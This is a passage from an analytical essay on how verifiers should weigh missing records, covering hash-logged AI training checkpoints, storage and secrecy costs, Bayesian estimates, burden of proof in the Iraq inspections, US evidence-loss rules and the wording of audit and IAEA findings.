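The same method works for checkpoints. *SciCheck* combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. The person training the model records that final hash in a shared ledger at the end of each pass through the data. To prove later that a checkpoint was among 1,000 others, they need to show only about ten hashes. *OVIG* also requires the developer to commit to its evidence before anyone knows which parts the auditors will check.

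Some of this already works on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes software that trains a model and signs a record of the process that includes hashes of the files, so a verifier can check whether anyone changed the files afterwards. The software handles fairly simple tasks, such as sorting images into categories, which are far less demanding than training a large language model.

None of these methods can prove that every event was logged. If logging was off while a job ran, the chain links the entry before the job to the entry after it, and every hash still matches. A deposited copy of the log is missing the same event, and a developer can commit only to checkpoints that it saved.

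A log that makes an entry every minute, even when the chips are idle, would reduce this problem because a missing hour would be visible. The invented developer would also have had records of its idle time. But an entry can be wrong, so the verifier should compare the log with a measurement that the developer doesn't control. For example, the log might show idle chips while the electricity meter shows them working. An intact hash chain wouldn't rule this out, because it only proves that nobody has changed the entries since they were made.

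### Storage costs and trade secrets

Keeping user data adds very little cost, although developers may object that keeping everything is too expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text that goes into a large model for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

Checkpoints are much bigger. A developer needs roughly 14 bytes per parameter to resume training, so each checkpoint in the accounting example would take up 5.6 terabytes, and 1,000 would take up 5,600 terabytes. The disks would cost about $250,000 at the price that Baker and colleagues use, $90 for two terabytes. The declared run used 16 million chip-hours, which would cost $32 million at $2 each. Keeping one copy of every checkpoint would therefore add less than 1% to the cost of the run, though servers and backups would increase this. A company that also runs hundreds of experiments would have a stronger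 case for deleting some checkpoints. It could still keep their hashes, since 1,000 hashes fit into about 32 kilobytes.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A checkpoint is a working copy of the model, so anyone who steals one may not need to train their own. Developers are unlikely to give their checkpoints to a foreign inspectorate, or even to a neutral third party without strong encryption.

Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the training in a small computing centre that both sides guard. The verifier would supply the chips and protect them from tampering, while the developer would control what information left the building, ideally just "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted facility "a tall order". Another option is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. The UK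 AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, but the pilot tested finished models and did not check how they were trained. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

Privacy is a reason to delete logs quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might keep users' data for only a few days if the verifier finds no discrepancies, or keep just a small random sample. Either would protect users, but if the verifier had a new question a month later, the developer would truthfully answer that most of the data no longer existed. The agreement should therefore specify when the developer will delete each kind of record, and the verifier should finish its checks before then or ask the developer to keep the records the verifier still needs.

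## Deciding what a missing record shows

After the searches, samples and interviews, a verifier usually has conflicting evidence but must still write a finding. It must estimate how likely it is that the inspected party broke the rules, and decide who bears the consequences if the evidence is inconclusive. Governments and their analysts have sometimes confused these two tasks, most damagingly over Iraq.

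### How far the claim should change the estimate

Bayesian inference, which researchers have applied to reprocessing waste, can also show how much a no-records claim should change a verifier's mind. One example, with invented numbers, is the state that says its soldiers blew up 40 rockets and that it has no record of this. Before the state gave this answer, the verifier saw a 30% chance that it still had some of the rockets, which would be a violation. The verifier expects 80% of states that kept rockets to claim that they have no records, and 30% of states that destroyed their rockets to say the same thing truthfully.

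Out of 1,000 states in this position, the verifier would expect these numbers:

| | Still have rockets | Destroyed them |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 300 | 700 |
| Claim to have no records | 240 | 210 |
| Make the claim, and a search finds nothing | 72 | 210 |

Of the 450 states that make the claim, 240 (about 53%) still have rockets. The claim raises the chance of a violation from 30% to 53%, which is a good reason to investigate but far from proof.

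The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the claim is if the state kept rockets than if it destroyed them. Here it is 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

The claim raises the odds of a violation from 3:7 to 8:7, or from 30% to about 53%. If honest states lose their records 60% of the time instead of 30%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.3 and the claim raises the chance of a violation only to about 36%.

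The verifier therefore has reason to check how often records are lost innocently, particularly since even the British and American governments could not fully document their own nuclear material. The verifier could ask the same army for its records of destroying ordinary ammunition that year. If most of those are missing too, 60% may be realistic. If the army has all of them and lacks only the sheet for the rockets, the right figure is much lower. At 5%, the claim would raise the chance of a violation to 87%.

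Next, suppose the verifier searches for hidden records, such as storage lists for the rockets. If such records exist, the search has a 70% chance of finding them. It would expose 168 of the 240 violators and find nothing in the other 72 or in the 210 honest states. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the chance of a violation from 53% to about 26%.

This assumes that every state with hidden rockets also has hidden records. If half of them burned their records and kept the rockets, finding nothing in the same search would lower the chance of hidden rockets only to about 43%.

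The result also depends on who controlled the search:

| How the search was run | Chance of finding hidden records | Chance of a violation if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier chose the places and searched them | 70% | 26% |
| The state chose the places and the verifier watched | 30% | 44% |
| The state searched alone | 5% | 52% |

In February 2003 Iraq appointed a commission under a former oil minister, General Amer Rashid, to look for documents about the elimination of its weapons. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, said the commission had wide powers to search offices, factories and private houses. Any documents it found could have been useful, because inspectors could have tested them. But the inspectors would have learned very little if it had found nothing, since a government hiding papers could have arranged the same result.

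Verifiers can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Before the 2003 invasion, some American analysts were starting to think that Iraq had little left of its chemical weapons programme. Then an informant reported that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories, and the analysts reasoned that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The informant had made up his story, so both estimates were wrong for the same reason. Analysts also saw more activity at Iraqi ammunition depots in satellite pictures from 2002, but they did not realise how many more pictures the satellites were taking.

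### Who has to prove what

When the chance of a violation is 26% or 53%, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. UNSCOM held that Iraq had it. In April 1998 it told the Security Council that giving Iraq a finite list of questions would transfer "the onus of establishing the basic facts" from Iraq to the inspectors. Al-Sahaf and colleagues quoted this passage to the Council two months later to attack it.

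UNSCOM had good grounds for its position. Iraq had accepted a duty to destroy its weapons under international supervision but then destroyed many of them in secret, so it had caused the lack of proof. If missing proof counted in a state's favour, any state could benefit from burning its records. Blix made a similar argument in February 2003. He said he understood that Iraq might find it hard to provide evidence in every case, but that finding it was not the inspectors' task. He pointed to South Africa, which had won the world's confidence through two years of wholehearted cooperation.

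The IAEA's model safeguards agreement also puts much of the burden on the state. The agency's board can report a state to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that it has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The board doesn't have to prove diversion, though it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

Critics of this approach answer that a government can't produce a record that never existed, even if it has a duty to. South Africa was a hard example for Iraq to follow, because South Africa still had logbooks for each bomb. The argument about burning records is much weaker when they were lost in a flood or destroyed under a routine rule. Iraq also couldn't be sure that proof would help, and a government that expects punishment either way has little reason to look hard for old papers. Arms Control Association's *Iraq* recounts that in 1997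 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed, and implied that they would stay while Saddam Hussein ruled.

Iraq's delegation made the opposite case in 1998. It said that a criminal court would have let Iraq examine the evidence against it, whereas UNSCOM made it answer allegations without always showing the evidence for them. In a 2003 reply published by ReliefWeb, Iraq similarly said that Colin Powell, then the American secretary of state, had no evidence for his accusations and that months of intensive inspections had found no sign of banned weapons.

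If honest and dishonest parties are equally likely to be unable to produce a document, the failure to produce it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether a party is honest. Punishing that failure would punish honest parties for bad luck or bad filing.

A state can't prove that there is no rocket anywhere on its territory, but it can show where it destroyed 40 rockets and who was there, so it is too sweeping to say that nobody can prove a negative. On 12 February 2003 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had helped destroy chemical weapons in 1991. Blix welcomed the list because inspectors could interview the people on it, and he asked for a similar one for biological weapons. Iraq could have provided both lists years earlier. Its reply to Powell also claimed that nobody could conceal the production of such weapons, although Iraq had hidden its own biological programme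 from inspectors for four years. Inspectors also couldn't safely share everything they knew, because a dishonest government could then adjust its story to fit.

International judges have looked for a position between these two. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not search Albania for evidence of who had laid them. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But the Court let Britain rely more freely on inference and indirect evidence, and concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

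The same court discussed missing records more directly in the *Diallo* case (2010), about a Guinean businessman whom Congo had detained and expelled. Guinea didn't have to prove that Congo had denied him his procedural rights, because a government that follows its procedures can usually produce documents showing that it did. But the judges added that a lack of documents does not always show a breach. Whether it does depends on whether the duty normally produces written records and on how much time has passed.

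Verifiers could sensibly take the same approach. The inspected party should have to search properly, explain the loss in detail and name witnesses, because only it can do those things. Once the party has done this, a verifier that still suspects hidden weapons should have to point to specific evidence, such as a photograph or a purchase that the explanation doesn't cover.

Analysts shouldn't use their government's rule about proof to estimate the facts. Before the 2003 war, American policy was that Iraq had to prove it had no banned weapons, and intelligence analysts then applied the same standard to their own estimates. CIA nuclear specialists said afterwards that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. By that standard, almost nothing inspectors could have reported would have changed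 the analysts' minds.

### Adverse inference in American courts

American courts can penalize a party that loses evidence. One penalty is an adverse inference, in which the judge or jury assumes that the missing evidence would have hurt that party. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed the loss of electronic evidence in federal lawsuits. According to the law-journal article *Rule 37(e)* (2015), some appeals courts had previously allowed an adverse inference even when the party was only careless.

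A judge now has to work through several questions:

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information? The duty begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. Breaking some other retention rule does not by itself establish it.
2. Did the party lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps? The rule doesn't require perfection, and judges expect more from a large company with experienced lawyers than from an individual.
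3. Can the other side restore or replace it? If a copy survives elsewhere, the judge can't impose any penalty under this rule.
4. Did the loss prejudice the other side, meaning that it harmed that side's ability to make its case? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge allow an adverse inference, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party that lost the evidence.

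The last question doesn't depend on the fourth, so if a party acted with that intent, the judge can impose the most severe penalties without a separate finding of prejudice. Allman (2024) describes the required state of mind as "specific intent", a much higher standard than carelessness.

A Nevada case from March 2015 shows what the rule changed. A supermarket lost its video of the place where a customer fell, although it knew ten days after the accident that she had hired a lawyer. The store argued that the world isn't perfect and employees don't always follow policies. The judge called this a "cavalier disregard" of its duties and allowed an adverse inference. Under the rule, which took effect nine months later, a judge could have allowed that inference only after a finding that the store meant to keep the video from her.

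Prejudice is often hard to judge because nobody knows exactly what the lost evidence contained. Rule 37(e) doesn't specify which side has to prove prejudice and leaves judges to decide. In the past, courts have been more willing to infer prejudice when somebody destroyed the evidence deliberately or during a lawsuit, or when the evidence was central to the case.

These questions can be hard to answer, as in the dispute over Meta's upload logs. The two sides could disagree even about the first, since the lawsuit originally concerned training. Amazon's bills replace only part of what the lost 2024 logs would have shown. Even if a judge decided that Meta should have stopped its servers from overwriting the logs, the authors suing Meta would need evidence of intent to get an adverse inference, and leaving a routine deletion rule in place could be either deliberate or an oversight.

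Verifiers should be careful about copying this rule. It protects careless parties from losing a lawsuit over an honest mistake, which is reasonable when a judge can order searches and question witnesses under oath. An international inspectorate usually can't do either, so it could rarely prove intent. An arms-control or AI agreement could instead treat failure to keep a required record as a breach in itself, with a modest penalty. The verifier could then respond to a lost record without assuming that it was incriminating.

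### Wording a finding that the evidence can't settle

Financial auditors have standard wording for missing evidence. Under international auditing standards, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about one part of the accounts gives a qualified opinion. The auditor describes the problem and approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of it. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a disclaimer. To give an adverse opinion, that the accounts are wrong, the auditor needs evidence that they are. The auditor therefore never has to treat a missing invoice as proof of fraud, and readers can see how much of the accounts the problem affects.

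The IAEA also words its conclusions according to what it could check. For a state with only a standard safeguards agreement, it can normally conclude that the nuclear material the state declared remained in peaceful use. It says this about all of a state's nuclear material only if the state has also accepted wider inspections and the agency has found no sign of anything undeclared. In February 1999 it reported no indications that Iraq had kept meaningful amounts of weapons-usable nuclear material or could produce much of it. It added that it could not verify this with absolute certainty because such material and the means to produce it can be hidden.

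The IAEA had handled another Iraqi case well in 1995. Journalists had received papers, supposedly from the Iraqi government, which suggested that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA compared the papers with genuine Iraqi correspondence, interviewed Iraqis inside and outside the government, and took environmental samples. It concluded that the papers were not authentic and, separately, that it had no credible evidence of the activities they described. The second finding was necessary because a forged document can describe real activities.

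For years the OPCW reported that Syria's declaration "cannot be considered accurate and complete". This finding was about the declaration, so inspectors could make it without knowing whether the missing chemicals still existed. It remained correct when they found undeclared bombs after Assad's fall. But readers couldn't tell from the quoted wording whether the gaps came from lost papers or hidden weapons, so they had to read the details.

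UNSCOM's findings were less consistent. In June 1995, two months before Hussein Kamel's defection, UNSCOM told the Security Council that the remaining uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not suggest an effort to conceal them. By January 1999 it was warning that if Iraq failed to resolve certain priority issues, this would "point to more ominous explanations" for other gaps. UNSCOM went further than the evidence both times, and in 1999 it overlooked the possibility that Iraq had destroyed the weapons and couldn't prove it.

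Readers can also misunderstand careful wording. In June 2003, after the invasion, Blix was still warning the Security Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). But in 2002 American intelligence had estimated that Iraq held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. It based the estimate largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on what Iraqi factories could have produced, and did not make that clear to its readers.

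In a useful finding, the verifier states the size of the gap, what was checked, and who controlled the search. In the rocket example, the inspectors might write that they chose where to dig and recovered the remains of 25 of the 40 rockets. They would add that they have no evidence that the other 15 survive but can't confirm that those rockets were destroyed. They should also say whether they checked the declared total of 100.

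### The decisions open to a verifier

The same estimate can justify different decisions, depending on the harm each mistake would do. Let *H* be the harm of refusing to clear an honest party and *L* the harm of clearing a party that broke the rules. If those are the only two choices, the verifier should clear the party when the chance of a violation is below

*H* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

If wrongly clearing a violator is twice as harmful as wrongly refusing to clear a compliant state, the limit is 33%, and a verifier could accept the 26% chance of hidden rocket records that remained after its search found none. If it is nine times as harmful, the limit is 10%, and 26% is far too high. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the calculation shows why a verifier might accept a gap in the accounting for rifles that it couldn't accept for anthrax.

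In practice, a verifier has five choices:

- Accept the claim. This fits when other evidence closes the gap without relying on the party's word, as when inspectors recover all the missing rockets or a supplier's records account for them.
- Accept it with a stated uncertainty. This fits when the verifier can put an upper limit on what is missing and that amount would matter little. An AI developer with unexplained computing far below the legal threshold is an example.
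- Leave the question open. This makes sense while a particular test could still change the answer, as with the Syrian papers that the OPCW is still translating. The verifier should name the test and set a date, or the question may stay open for ever.
- Require continuing monitoring. This fits when nobody can reconstruct the past but inspectors could detect new production or use.
- Find non-compliance. This requires positive evidence of a violation, such as an undeclared weapon, or proof that the party broke a duty to disclose, keep records or admit inspectors.

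A finding of non-compliance should specify which duty the party broke. In June 2025, for example, the IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed for years to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The board could make that finding without proving that Iran was building a bomb.

Iraq had a strong case for continuing monitoring. Al-Sahaf and colleagues asked UNSCOM to move minor questions to the monitoring stage, and UNSCOM had said in 1993 that unfinished checks could continue during that stage. In March 1999 a UN panel concluded that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes was gone but that important issues remained. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel recommended monitoring that would be, "if anything, more intrusive" than before. The panel understood inspections, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and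 the IAEA.

The panel's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, told the Security Council that such monitoring would need full access to places, people and information (United Nations, 1999). Inspectors would also have to establish new baselines, which are up-to-date descriptions of each site, so that they could detect changes. Panel members thought this combined approach could also help confirm that Iraq had disarmed.

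Monitoring requires access, however, and Iraq kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out until November 2002. It also can't easily detect old shells that someone buried and forgot. But it can limit the damage from accepting a false claim, because anyone who wanted to use hidden materials would have to move them, test them or make more, and inspectors might notice. A party that really has lost its records can use monitoring to earn trust through its future conduct.

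These are some of the mistakes a verifier should look for before publishing its decision:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating "unaccounted for" as "still exists" | A gap in the accounts appears in the summary as a stockpile |
| Ignoring innocent loss | Nobody has checked how often the party loses harmless records |
| Giving a party's own search too much weight | The finding cites an empty search but doesn't say who chose the places |
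| Counting one source twice | Several estimates rise after a single informant's report |
| Demanding impossible proof | Inspectors can't name any available evidence that would satisfy them |
| Accepting a balance because it adds up | Every figure in it comes from the party's declaration |
| Treating a lie about the past as proof of a present violation | The finding lists false statements but no evidence of current weapons or activity |
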